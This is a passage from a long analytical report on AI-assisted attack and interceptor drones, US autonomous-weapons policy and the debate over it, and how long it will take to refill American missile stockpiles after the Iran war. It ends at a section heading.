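Pilots fly small attack drones by watching live video. The radio link is weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone is far from the pilot, close to the ground and often close to an enemy jammer. A pilot who loses the video in the last few hundred metres usually misses. With terminal autonomy, the pilot marks the target and the drone steers itself over this last stretch.

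A Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that the hit rates of manually flown drones had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex said of a strike on an apparent Russian tank 20 km away, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." The newsletter Trench Art reports that such guidance spread widely among short-range drones in 2025 and reached larger mid-range ones in 2026.

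The most quoted hit rates come from Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025), she wrote that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Breaking Defense (2025), reporting her findings, said that AI-assisted drones were three or four times as likely to hit, but her ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times.

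Nobody has published an independent trial of these drones under controlled conditions. The hit rates also depend on which drones the crews count. Suppose crews launch 100 drones and lose 40 to gunfire, faults and jamming before they reach the target area. If 45 of the remaining 60 hit, the hit rate is 75 per cent of the drones that arrived but 45 per cent of those launched. An army needs the lower figure to work out how many drones to buy. Pilots may also save their AI-guided drones for clear days and large vehicles, which would raise the hit rate even if the software made no difference.

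Breaking Defense reported that about 10,000 of Ukraine's drones, or 0.5 per cent, had AI guidance, and that Bondar thought Ukraine wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have it. The article's own figures do not support its prediction of a twelvefold increase in killing power. If half the drones hit 3.5 times as often, the same number of drones would score about 2.25 times as many hits. To reach twelvefold, Ukraine would also have to buy more than five times as many drones, but the figures imply no increase in the total, since 10,000 drones at 0.5 per cent and a million at 50 per cent both work out to two million.

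Autonomy may matter as much for reducing the number of soldiers each strike takes as for reducing the number of drones. Bondar and Matt Mande write in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that a typical strike by one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator and a commander. Software that let one pilot handle several drones would increase the number of strikes even if the hit rate stayed the same.

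AI is only one way to counter jamming. Ukraine and Russia both fly drones that trail a thin optical cable, which carries video and commands without a radio signal. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but a person keeps control until impact. A rise in either army's hit rate since 2024 may therefore not be due to AI.

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* judged that these drones could perform tasks they had trained for but still needed an operator to identify targets or adapt the software to new surroundings. The best evidence of change since then is the Hornet, a fixed-wing drone that the American company Perennial Autonomy supplies to Ukraine. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting, at ranges of up to 200 km or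 more. That is far beyond a trial, but the claim rests on one source and includes no hit rate. The software's precise role is also very difficult to know, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. A Hornet that follows a lorry its pilot has marked is much less autonomous than one that searches a road for lorries.

Russia has gone furthest toward complete onboard autonomy with its V2U drone. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Bondar and Mande agree, but they write that nobody has yet fielded a system with complete onboard autonomy. Later in the same paper, however, they say that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The more cautious statement fits the evidence better, because no public count shows how many V2Us found a target, how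 many hit it, or how many attacked the wrong target.

### Interceptor drones

Ukraine began using human-piloted interceptor drones against Shaheds in August 2025. From that November to mid-June 2026, these interceptors made dozens of AI-assisted strikes, according to a New York Times report that the blogger JL (2026) reposted. Ukraine stops thousands of Russian drones every month, so AI-assisted strikes made up well under 1 per cent of the total. Later use may be much higher, because at least one manufacturer has been fitting terminal guidance to its interceptors since March at no extra cost.

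The function works much like lock-on against a tank. The pilot brings the interceptor within sight of the Shahed, confirms the target and presses a button, and the interceptor closes the remaining distance, up to about 2 km. This should help most at night and against faster drones, when pilots have little time to correct their aim. Neither Ukraine nor the manufacturers have published separate hit rates for guided and manual interceptions.

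These interceptor drones are cheap to use even if they often miss. If one costs $3,000 and succeeds half the time, stopping each Shahed costs $6,000 on average, less than 1 per cent of the price of an AMRAAM. They do little to preserve American Patriot stocks, because American crews rarely fired Patriots at drones. Small Wars Journal makes a similar point about American equivalents such as Coyote and Roadrunner, describing them as real progress against drones but not a strategy in themselves.

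### LUCAS in Iran and Israeli loitering munitions

US forces launched LUCAS drones alongside Tomahawks on 28 February, according to Small Wars Journal's *Shahed vs Clone* (2026). *Iran strike was Pentagon's 1st use of 1-way drones, CENTCOM says* (Beynon, 2026) reports that Central Command called this the Pentagon's first use of one-way drones in combat, and that it came about three months after the first notable field test. The claim holds only for long-range drones, since American soldiers had fired the Switchblade, a small one-way drone that fits in a backpack, in Afghanistan more than a decade earlier.

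Six days into the Iran war, Admiral Cooper praised the LUCAS drones (The War Zone, *LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Lauded as Indispensable by U.S. Admiral*, 2026), and the Pentagon soon planned to mass-produce them (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War*, 2026). Neither fact shows how well the drones worked, and Army Recognition's *U.S. Conducts First Combat Use of LUCAS Kamikaze Drone* noted that Central Command had not disclosed how many it fired or how many arrived. They flew mainly against fixed sites such as command posts, air defences and launch sites, which a drone can reach by coordinates alone. Their use in Iran is therefore evidence for cheap drones in general, but little evidence about AI.

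Israel makes several loitering munitions, one-way drones that can circle while they look for a target. The Harop, a successor to the Harpy, carries a camera so that an operator can choose the target or call off the attack. India used Harops against Pakistan's air defences in May 2025. India said it had neutralised an air defence system at Lahore, while Pakistan said on 8 May that it had shot down 25 of the drones. These claims aren't enough to calculate a hit rate without knowing how many Harops India launched, and both governments had a reason to exaggerate. Israel does not publish hit rates for its own use of loitering munitions in Gaza or either Iran war.

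### The cost of destroying one target

A cheap weapon that usually fails can cost more than an expensive one that usually works. The fair comparison is

cost per target destroyed = unit cost / (chance of arrival × chance of a kill on arrival)

The kill probability is the two chances multiplied together. The table uses the published prices of $35,000 for a LUCAS and $2.5 million for a Tomahawk. The percentages are assumptions because the Pentagon publishes neither chance. For strong defences, the drone's 10 per cent chance of arrival is based on Ukraine's experience in April 2026, when 595 of the 6,583 drones Russia launched, including decoys, hit a target.

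| Target | Weapon | Arrival | Kill on arrival | Weapons per target destroyed | Cost per target destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, weak defences | LUCAS | 80% | 60% | 2.1 | $73,000 |
| Radar, weak defences | Tomahawk | 95% | 90% | 1.2 | $2.9 million |
| Radar, strong defences | LUCAS | 10% | 60% | 17 | $580,000 |
| Radar, strong defences | Tomahawk | 70% | 90% | 1.6 | $4.0 million |
| Concrete building, strong defences | LUCAS | 10% | 2% | 500 | $17.5 million |
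| Concrete building, strong defences | Tomahawk | 70% | 60% | 2.4 | $6.0 million |

The drone is far cheaper against a radar, even when nine in ten fail to arrive. Against the concrete building it is about three times as expensive as a Tomahawk, because its 40-pound warhead does little to thick walls and the Tomahawk's weighs 1,000 pounds. Even that comparison makes the drone look better than it is, because it assumes that an army would send 500 drones at one building. Defence Industry Europe's *United States Armed Forces deploy LUCAS one-way attack drones in combat operations* rules out using the drones against deeply fortified underground sites, however many are sent.

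Better software improves only some of the factors in this calculation. If terminal autonomy raised the chance that a drone reaching the radar kills it from 60 to 90 per cent, the cost per kill under strong defences would fall from $580,000 to $390,000. Guns and interceptors would still bring down nine drones in ten, and the warhead would be no larger. The gain is much larger for a short-range drone that fails mostly because of jamming. A $500 drone that hits 15 per cent of the time costs $3,300 per hit. If a guidance module raises the price to $700 and the hit rate to 75 per cent, the cost per hit falls to about $930.

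Range is the other limit. A LUCAS flies about 800 km, half as far as a Tomahawk, and takes more than four hours to cover that distance. It can reach southern and western Iran from bases around the Gulf, but it is poorly suited to targets that may move during the flight.

Drones can still save missiles when crews launch the two together. Suppose 20 LUCAS drones distract the defenders around a radar, raising a Tomahawk's chance of reaching it from 70 to 85 per cent. The cost in Tomahawks per radar falls by $700,000, which is what the drones cost. The attacker saves no money but uses 28 fewer Tomahawks for every 100 radars, and during a shortage those missiles are worth far more than their purchase price. Defence Industry Europe describes the LUCAS in this role, drawing out defences and using up interceptors so that other weapons get through.

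### Ten thousand cheap cruise missiles

The Pentagon is also buying low-cost cruise missiles, a class between drones and Tomahawks. On 13 May 2026 it announced agreements with Anduril, CoAspire, Leidos and Zone 5 for missiles that fit in shipping containers. The aim is at least 10,000 within three years, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon signs deals with industry to rapidly field 10,000 low-cost missiles* (2026). All four companies already had a missile in development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Missile Program Could Pair with Air Force’s Affordable Munitions Push*, and Leidos expects to build 3,000.

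Reuters' *Pentagon strikes agreements with defense firms on containerized missiles* (2026) says the agreements could let the Pentagon acquire 10,000 missiles over three years from 2027. The agreements set terms for later production contracts and are not orders, though the Pentagon planned to start buying test missiles in June 2026. A second programme, which The War Zone's *USAF Plans To Buy 28,000 Low-Cost Cruise Missiles In Five Years* described in July, covers 28,000 missiles launched from aircraft. The two totals add up to 38,000, but both depend on tests, money from Congress and factories that have never built at that rate.

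The Reuters report gives no price. If one of these missiles cost $400,000, arrived half the time and destroyed 60 per cent of the targets it reached, each target destroyed would take 3.3 missiles and cost $1.3 million. At those rates, 10,000 missiles would destroy 3,000 targets. Destroying that many well-defended radars would take about 4,800 Tomahawks, more than the whole prewar stock. Destroying even half as many targets would matter a great deal to an attacker by the end of the decade.

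The agreements on low-cost strike missiles do nothing for supplies in 2026. *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (Novelly and Williams, 2026) reports experts' view that low-cost munitions will not immediately fix the shortage the Iran war caused. The missiles attack targets on the ground or at sea, while the worst American shortage is of Patriot and THAAD interceptors. Cheap strike missiles can ease that shortage only indirectly, by destroying launchers before they fire. Small Wars Journal calls the agreements "a good start" but warns against expecting a force built mainly on drones to win a large war.

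### The American rule

US policy does not prohibit weapons that choose their own targets, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* noted in March 2026. The main rule is a Pentagon policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

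Three senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, must approve an autonomous weapon before a company or service can formally develop it. Senior officials must approve it again before troops receive it. The developers must test it realistically against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask the operator.

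Many weapons do not need the senior review. Lock-on drones are exempt because a person chose the target, which makes them semi-autonomous. Supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend a base or a crewed ship against a sudden or very large attack and aim at objects rather than people. An interceptor drone that launched itself when radar detected a Shahed could qualify for this second exemption. A new weapon like the Harpy, sent to search enemy territory for radars, would need both approvals. The deputy secretary of defence can waive most of the review for an urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense.

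On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The 2023 text therefore remains the latest public rule, though an unpublished revision may exist.

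Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected a week after the order, asking Hegseth how he would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgement (Gallego, 2026). He warned of friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That would stop a defence secretary from dropping the phrase, but the bill does not define it, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

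Bondar and Mande want the directive to cover targeting software as well as the weapons it commands, because the software may soon make the decision to strike. Just Security argues that tighter definitions would be enough. The disagreement matters most for a system such as Maven. If such a system assigned targets to simple drones without a person's approval, the drones might be no more autonomous than a JDAM, even though no human had chosen the targets.

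The Pentagon is building an organisation to use such weapons in large numbers. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and it is due to start operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Objections to weapons that choose targets

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons. Its ethical objection, which many governments share, is that a machine cannot understand the value of a human life and should not decide to end one. Defenders answer that a person does decide, by launching the weapon into a particular area. That answer is persuasive for a Harpy sent to attack radars in a desert, but much weaker for a drone that looks for soldiers in a town, where the person who launched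 it can't know whom it will find.

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Critics doubt that software can make the second judgement, which depends on why the target matters that day. Supporters reply that commanders can make it before launch if they limit the weapon to certain objects, a small area and a short time. This reply becomes weaker the longer the weapon searches, because a bus may have stopped beside the target since the commander last looked. Image models also make false detections, which an analyst using Maven can reject but an autonomous drone would attack without review.

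Critics also fear that nobody will be held responsible for a wrongful killing, since the commander did not choose the victim and the programmer did not launch the weapon. The directive makes the people who authorise and operate these weapons formally responsible for following the laws of war, but a court would still have to decide whether the commander could have foreseen the mistake. Records of what the weapon detected and why it attacked would help, although a one-way drone destroys any record it has not already transmitted.

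Britain's defence ministry uses the phrase "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. That arguably demands more than the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can be exercised when the weapon is designed and launched. In September 2025, 42 states told a United Nations expert group that its draft text was ready to serve as a basis for negotiating international rules.

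Bondar and Mande respond to calls for delay by arguing that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", since Russia learns from every attack while the United States deliberates. They propose building experience in exercises before the next war forces a decision. This is a reasonable compromise, because exercises reveal errors without killing anyone. The argument from Russia's lead is less convincing, given the doubt about what its drones can do. Critics of an arms race can also point out that Russia and the United States both built their own versions of Iran's Shahed drone within a few years. Other armies could copy a cheap drone that chooses its own targets just as readily.

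## Estimating how long it takes to refill a stockpile

Armies can copy a cheap drone and build it by the thousand within a few years. CSIS expects the United States to need three years or more to replace the Tomahawks and Patriots it has fired at Iran, even though it already has factories that make them. News reports often estimate the wait by dividing the number of missiles fired by a year's output. This gives a reasonable first guess, but it leaves out the delay before newly ordered missiles arrive and the foreign customers waiting for the same missiles.

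### Five steps

An analyst can improve on simple division as follows:

1. Choose a target and count the missing missiles. Most estimates use the prewar stock, although war planners want more than that. JINSA's *Arsenal of Procrastination*, from a Washington research group, argues that merely refilling the stocks would leave the country open to the same shortage in the next crisis.
2. Add up the missiles already on order, by the month when the factory should deliver them.
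3. Date the first delivery from new orders. Add the months it takes to sign a contract to the lead time, which is the number of months between signing and delivery.
4. Allow for growth in output, but only as far as funded orders will pay for it.
5. Subtract the missiles that will go to other countries.

The stock is full again in the first month when total deliveries to the country's own forces equal the number fired.

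In May, Cancian and Park published refill dates for the seven missile types that CSIS calls critical. They illustrate the third step with the JASSM order in the budget for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. They expected the Pentagon to sign the contract six months into the year, the first missile to arrive 36 months later and the last 11 months after that. The first JASSM would therefore arrive in April 2030 and the last in March 2031.

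The Pentagon's budget books help with the fourth step because they give three production rates for each missile. The lowest is the minimum needed to keep the line running. The middle rate is based on a single eight-hour shift, five days a week, and the highest is based on several shifts using existing tools. A factory working near the highest rate can't increase output much without new buildings or machines.

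However, the books usually omit delivery dates for missiles bought through reconciliation, a one-time spending law that Congress passes outside the yearly budget bills. Most of the missile money in the 2027 request was to come through reconciliation, so CSIS had to estimate delivery dates from recent lead times.

### Tomahawk

CSIS puts recent Tomahawk production at fewer than 200 a year. At that rate, replacing 1,000 missiles would take at least five years, until the spring of 2031. Cancian and Park themselves project late 2030.

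A rough version of their calculation starts with the 785 Tomahawks the navy requested in the 2027 budget. CSIS expects the first of them in March 2030, after a lead time of 34 months. Until then, only earlier, smaller orders add to the stock. At the past decade's average of 86 a year, those orders would deliver about 330 missiles between May 2026 and March 2030, leaving 670 still to replace. If the 785 then arrive evenly over a year, or about 65 a month, the navy would finish replacing the 670 in a little over ten months, around the start of 2031.

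Simple division and the delivery schedule give nearly the same date for refilling the stockpile, but they differ widely on how many missiles will be replaced before then. Simple division implies that the navy will have replaced about 600 missiles by the spring of 2029, while the delivery schedule implies about 260. Simple division would therefore badly mislead an official who wants to know how many Tomahawks the country would have for a war in 2029.

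The 49 Tomahawks that US forces fired on 10 June delay the refill by less than a month at the later delivery rate, but allied orders could delay it much more. Japan is waiting for 400 missiles, Australia has bought more than 200 and the Netherlands 175, which together nearly equal the navy's 785. CSIS notes reports that the Pentagon may delay Japan's missiles to refill its own stock first, although a Japanese destroyer has just been modified to carry them. Raytheon, the only maker of Tomahawks in the United States, aims to be able to build more than 1,000 a year. At that rate it could build the American and allied missiles in about a year and a half, compared with almost eight years at 200 a year.

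### The other six types

The table gives CSIS's May projections. The arrival dates for the JASSM and the Standard Missiles follow from its lead times.

| Missile | Recent output (a year) | Requested for 2027 | First of those arrive | Back to prewar stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | Under 200 | 785 | March 2030 | Late 2030 |
| THAAD | 96 | 857 | Mid-2029 | End of 2029 |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | About 650 | 3,203 | May 2029 | Mid-2029 or later |
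| SM-3 | Not given | 214 | Around the end of 2029 | Early 2029 |
| SM-6 | Not given | 540 | Around the end of 2029 | Early 2029 |
| JASSM | Nearly 500 (average bought) | Not given | April 2030 | Several months to a year |
| PrSM | Not given | Not given | Not given | A few months |

Simple division can also be too pessimistic, as with the JASSM. Replacing 1,100 missiles at 500 a year would take more than two years, but CSIS expects it to take several months to a year because unusually large recent orders are about to arrive. Orders from allies, including Poland's for 821, could slow this if the Pentagon fills them on time.

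The PrSM stockpile will recover fastest because the army had so few of the missiles to begin with. The army approved PrSM for full production only in July 2025, and a factory at full speed can replace the 40 to 70 fired by the ceasefire in a few months. But PrSM also has to replace ATACMS, so refilling the PrSM stockpile won't by itself restore the army's ability to strike at long range. If officials are right that the army has used virtually all of its ATACMS, perhaps a thousand missiles, replacing those with PrSM as well would take years.

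The Patriot date in the table is already outdated. The United States gets about half of the 650 interceptors built each year, or about 325. At that rate, replacing the 1,060 to 1,430 fired before the April ceasefire would take 3.3 to 4.4 years. Replacing the 230 or so fired after the ceasefire would add about eight months.

### Why the stocks were low

After the Cold War, American planners mostly prepared for short wars against regional powers. The campaigns of the next two decades seemed to support that choice, because forces fighting the Taliban and the Islamic State needed many cheap guided bombs but few interceptors or long-range missiles.

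Missiles also compete for money with aircraft and ships. In its list of reasons for the shortage, CSIS explains that a ship serves for 30 years and its presence may discourage an enemy, while a missile sits in a bunker until a war starts or its service life ends. The services have therefore often cut missile orders to pay for something else.

Small orders led to small factories. Pentagon officials have blamed their own short-term contracts, which left companies unsure whether orders would continue the next year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years*. Mergers also left fewer factories that could help with production. A 2022 Pentagon review found five large contractors, down from 51 in the 1990s, and three makers of tactical missiles, down from 13.

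Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives more weight to the design of the weapons. In *The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter China* (John, 2026), he says the arsenal consists of systems that are "exquisite, expensive, and hard to produce". The JASSM is a good test of that explanation because it costs about as much as a Tomahawk and is at least as complex, but the air force bought nearly 500 a year for a decade while the navy bought 86 Tomahawks. US forces have fired a similar number of each, but only the Tomahawk stock will take years to recover. Steady buying seems to have mattered more than simple design, at least for cruise missiles. Interceptors may be a harder case, because the United States has never bought THAAD in comparable numbers.

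### How far Ukraine matters

Transfers to Ukraine explain part of the Patriot shortage and almost none of the shortages of other munitions. Ukraine has received about 600 Patriot interceptors, not all of them from American depots. Without those transfers, the army would have started the war with at most about 2,900 interceptors instead of 2,330. US forces have fired about 1,550 since February, two-thirds of the actual starting stock, so at most about 1,350 would be left instead of about 780. That difference is large, but well below the number fired.

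Missiles sent to Ukraine affect American stockpiles differently depending on the program that supplies them. Under the Prioritized Ukraine Requirements List, NATO countries pay for weapons that come straight out of American stocks. Under the older Ukraine Security Assistance Initiative, the Pentagon orders new missiles, and the factory sends them to Ukraine as it builds them. These missiles don't come out of American stocks, but they take up production that could have refilled those stocks.

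That second effect may be larger than the first over the next few years. Ukraine was receiving 12 interceptors a month in the autumn, or 144 a year. If the United States took them all, its share of annual output would rise from 325 to 469, and replacing 1,550 missiles would take 3.3 years instead of 4.8. The actual saving could be smaller, because European governments have paid for some of those interceptors and could claim them for their own stocks. CSIS thinks the Pentagon may push Ukraine's deliveries further back in the queue.

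### Why money doesn't buy speed

A missile factory can only finish as many missiles as its scarcest part allows:

missiles per month = the smallest of (motors, seekers, other parts, assembly, tests)

Suppose a plant can assemble 2,000 interceptors a year but receives only 1,200 seekers, the sensors that guide a missile to its target, and 900 rocket motors. It can complete only 900 interceptors. Doubling the size of the assembly hall would not raise output, and doubling the supply of motors would raise it only to 1,200, the number of seekers.

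Northrop Grumman and L3Harris, which bought Aerojet Rocketdyne, make most of the large solid-fuel motors in American missiles. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a $1 billion investment in L3Harris's missile business, which is fairly strong evidence that it sees motors as a bottleneck. New motor plants are slow to open because workers handle explosive material and the army or navy must test the motors before accepting them. Boeing makes the Patriot interceptor's seeker, so Lockheed Martin, which builds the missile, cannot increase production by itself. Horowitz said that fixing such single-source supplies would help but take time.

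Some materials come mainly from China, including samarium, a rare-earth metal used in the small, heat-resistant magnets that move the fins of many missiles. China began to require export licences for samarium in April 2025. The American reserve of strategic materials offers limited protection. The number of materials in shortfall rose by 167 per cent between fiscal years 2019 and 2023, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says DOD Lacks Data for Managing National Defense Stockpile*, though this figure is older and covers many materials that missiles do not use. It is hard to say how many months Chinese controls have added to any missile's delivery. CSIS bases its dates on production rates and lead times, with no separate allowance for a cut in supplies, so a strict Chinese ban would make them too early.

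Production of even a simple munition can fall behind schedule. General Dynamics was to run three new production lines for artillery shells at an army-funded plant, but it missed milestones and the army issued stop-work orders. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in July that by May the army planned to use only two lines, making 20,000 shells a month. The company has since agreed to invest more of its own money to finish the work. Unlike missiles, shells have no seeker or rocket motor, so companies' promises to triple missile output within a few years deserve at least as much caution.

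### Capacity, orders and deliveries

Announcements about missile production often mix up several stages that lie years apart.

| Stage | What it means | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity goal | A company plans to be able to build this many | 2,000 Patriot interceptors a year |
| Budget request | The Pentagon has asked for the money | 3,203 Patriot interceptors |
| Appropriation | Congress has provided the money | None yet for that request |
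| Contract | The company must build them | $24.4 billion for SM-6 |
| Delivery | The military has them | About 325 Patriot interceptors a year |

Sources give different dates for Lockheed Martin's goal of making 2,000 Patriot interceptors a year. The company's January agreement with the Pentagon set out a seven-year plan, which would end at the start of 2033, but John (2026) says in *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran* that the company is aiming for 2030. If output rises in equal yearly steps from 600 in 2026, the faster plan produces about 6,500 interceptors by the end of 2030 and the slower one about 5,000. The difference of 1,500 is roughly the number that US forces have fired in this war. Analysts who cite the goal should therefore give its date, and 2033 is the safer assumption unless deliveries rise fast enough to meet the earlier date.

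The source of the growth is also unclear. CSIS writes that existing tools and buildings could already support a surge to 2,000 a year. If so, Lockheed Martin mainly needs more workers and parts, and could in principle move faster than a company that has to build a new plant. THAAD production is slower to expand because Lockheed Martin needs new facilities and tools to go from 96 interceptors a year to its goal of 400. The 857 interceptors in the 2027 request would take about nine years to build at 96 a year, and just over two years at 400.

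Allies are also waiting for much of this output. CSIS estimated that foreign customers were already waiting for about 1,600 Patriot interceptors before the war, and several have ordered more since. Together with the American request, that makes about 4,800 missiles, or more than seven years of production at 650 a year. For THAAD, Lockheed Martin still owes Saudi Arabia part of a 2017 order for 360 interceptors, and the Emirates bought 96 in 2022. Both countries fired many of their own in the first weeks of the war and will probably order more. Refill dates that assume the Pentagon will keep putting its own THAAD orders first don't account for how this could harm relations with both governments, which the United States relies on for bases in the Gulf.

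A signed contract is much better evidence than a goal. On 1 October the navy awarded Raytheon $24.4 billion for SM-6 interceptors (Stone, 2026, *US Navy awards RTX’s Raytheon $24.4B for SM-6 missiles amid stockpile concerns*). At $4–5 million each, the award would buy about 5,000 to 6,000 missiles, more than four times the prewar stock. It probably covers several years of purchases, and an SM-6 takes around three years to arrive, so it will add few missiles to the stock before the end of the decade.

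Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said that firms must meet the production rates they agree to and "if they don't, there'll be penalties", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Munitions Acceleration Council identifies 14 ‘critical’ weapons for 2027* (2026). Outsiders will find it hard to check whether firms meet those rates. The Pentagon later gave companies 21 days to send ideas for faster production, but by 21 September it still would not discuss the answers, according to *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons* (Oliverio, 2026).

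### What Congress has funded for 2027

Congress had not passed a full-year defence budget for fiscal 2027 by early December 2026, so it had not funded the 785 Tomahawks, 857 THAADs or 3,203 Patriots on which CSIS based its refill dates.

A stopgap law that Trump signed in early September has kept the government running since 1 October and holds most programmes at 2026 levels until 11 December. It bars the Pentagon from starting production of new items or raising production rates above those of 2026, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The White House had asked for an exception for five munitions programmes, including Patriot, but Congress left it out, as Breaking Defense's *House passes funding stopgap averting government shutdown in October* (2026) reported. The law also provides none of the $87.6 billion in extra funding that the White House requested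 in June, partly for the war.

Another stopgap funding bill will probably come next. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the White House has suggested extending funding to 31 March, while some Democrats prefer February. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* reported that the White House asked Congress in November to protect munitions funding in the new stopgap.

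This delay can push back the refill dates. CSIS's Tomahawk projection implies a contract in May 2027, seven months into the fiscal year. If Congress doesn't approve the money until the end of March 2027 and the navy still needs seven months to sign, the first missiles arrive around August 2030 instead of March 2030, and the stockpile isn't refilled until the spring of 2031. The delay would be shorter if officials negotiated the contract while they waited for the money.

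The most detailed plan in Congress is a draft bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee released in November. It contains $47.2 billion for munitions, of which $40.6 billion would start multiyear contracts for nine types, including Tomahawk, Patriot, THAAD and PrSM, according to the committee's *Defense, 2027*. The administration wanted a similar amount for such contracts, $43.4 billion, but asked for it as one-time spending through reconciliation, while the committee wants it in the yearly budget.

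The Senate Appropriations Committee, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, calls paying for multiyear contracts with one-time money "a contradiction in terms". It argues that companies will not invest in new plants unless they expect orders to continue. It also notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, gives the same share for a $150 billion account. The committee has an interest in making this argument, since it writes the yearly bills and has much less control over reconciliation. But the argument fits the Tomahawk's history of small and uncertain orders, and the slow spending suggests that a lack of money was not the only limit in 2025.

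Cancian and Park concluded in May that the problem was time and no longer money, because both parties supported buying more. That was somewhat optimistic. In January Congress had largely bypassed a late request for $28 billion for munitions in the 2026 budget, according to Breaking Defense's *FY26 defense bill boosts budget by $8B* (2026), and the 2027 money is late. Whatever the political support, the lead time on a purchase starts only when the Pentagon can sign a contract. *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget*, from CNAS, another Washington research institute, judges that even the full request would not close the gap.

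### The GAO audit

On 19 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *DOD Munitions: Planning and Leadership Needed to Address Persistent Shortages* (GAO-27-109420), a study of how the Pentagon manages its munitions. It is the most authoritative public account of the problem inside the department. A House committee requested the study in 2024, before the war with Iran.

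GAO auditors found that the Pentagon has no overall plan linking production and funding to the number of munitions it needs, and no office in charge of fixing shortages. Officials told them that the services tend to react to events instead. For example, the army raised production of 155 mm artillery shells after the United States had sent many to its allies, but did not base the increase on the department's total needs. GAO warned that the Pentagon could end up with too many of some munitions while others stay scarce. A Munitions Acceleration Council has existed since July 2025 to speed up missile production, but it still had no signed charter in November 2026, according to John.

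The naval blogger CDR Salamander (2026) quotes the four recommendations in full in *GAO Looks at Munitions Shortfall*. Under them, the Pentagon would write a plan with long-term goals and ways to measure progress, give a named office the authority to carry it out, regularly compare its central inventory figures with the services' own records, and document how it combines the data. Lawrence (2026) reported in *The military lacks an 'overarching plan' to improve munition stockpiles* that Pentagon officials largely agreed. Two months earlier, the department's inspector general had acknowledged a munitions shortfall, according to CBS News' *Defense Department's inspector says U.S. is facing munition shortfall*.

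The public version of the audit does not name the munitions that are short. It is shortened from a classified report of 24 September, and the Pentagon judged inventory trends too sensitive to release. Al-Monitor's article on the audit, *Pentagon lacks unified plan to rebuild stockpiles drained by Iran war* (2026), mentions that by some estimates the war has used up nearly 80 per cent of the THAAD interceptors. That figure matches the leak to CNN in August, though in this context it could be mistaken for a GAO finding.

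GAO also did not calculate how much sooner a plan would have refilled the stocks. Planning could have led the navy to order more Tomahawks in 2020 and could now stop the services from competing for the same rocket motors, but it cannot shorten a 34-month lead time. Cancian told the Washington Examiner that few actions would help in the near term and that rebuilding would need a commitment lasting beyond the Trump administration.

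Since 2022, senior officials have been meant to get nearly up-to-date counts from a central tool, the Munitions Readiness Initiative. Before that, staff had to ask each service and could wait several days for an answer. GAO found that the Pentagon does not regularly check the tool against the services' own databases. If the percentages that officials leaked to reporters in August came from this tool, errors in the Pentagon's count could explain some of the disagreement with CSIS.

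## Testing a stockpile against a larger war

Whether the United States has enough missiles depends on how many it has and which war it might have to fight. About 2,000 Tomahawks would be plenty for a month of strikes on Yemen but could be too few for a long war with China. Outside analysts estimate how many it would need either by calculating from the enemy's forces or by running a wargame, a simulated conflict in which people make each side's decisions.

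### Calculating a requirement

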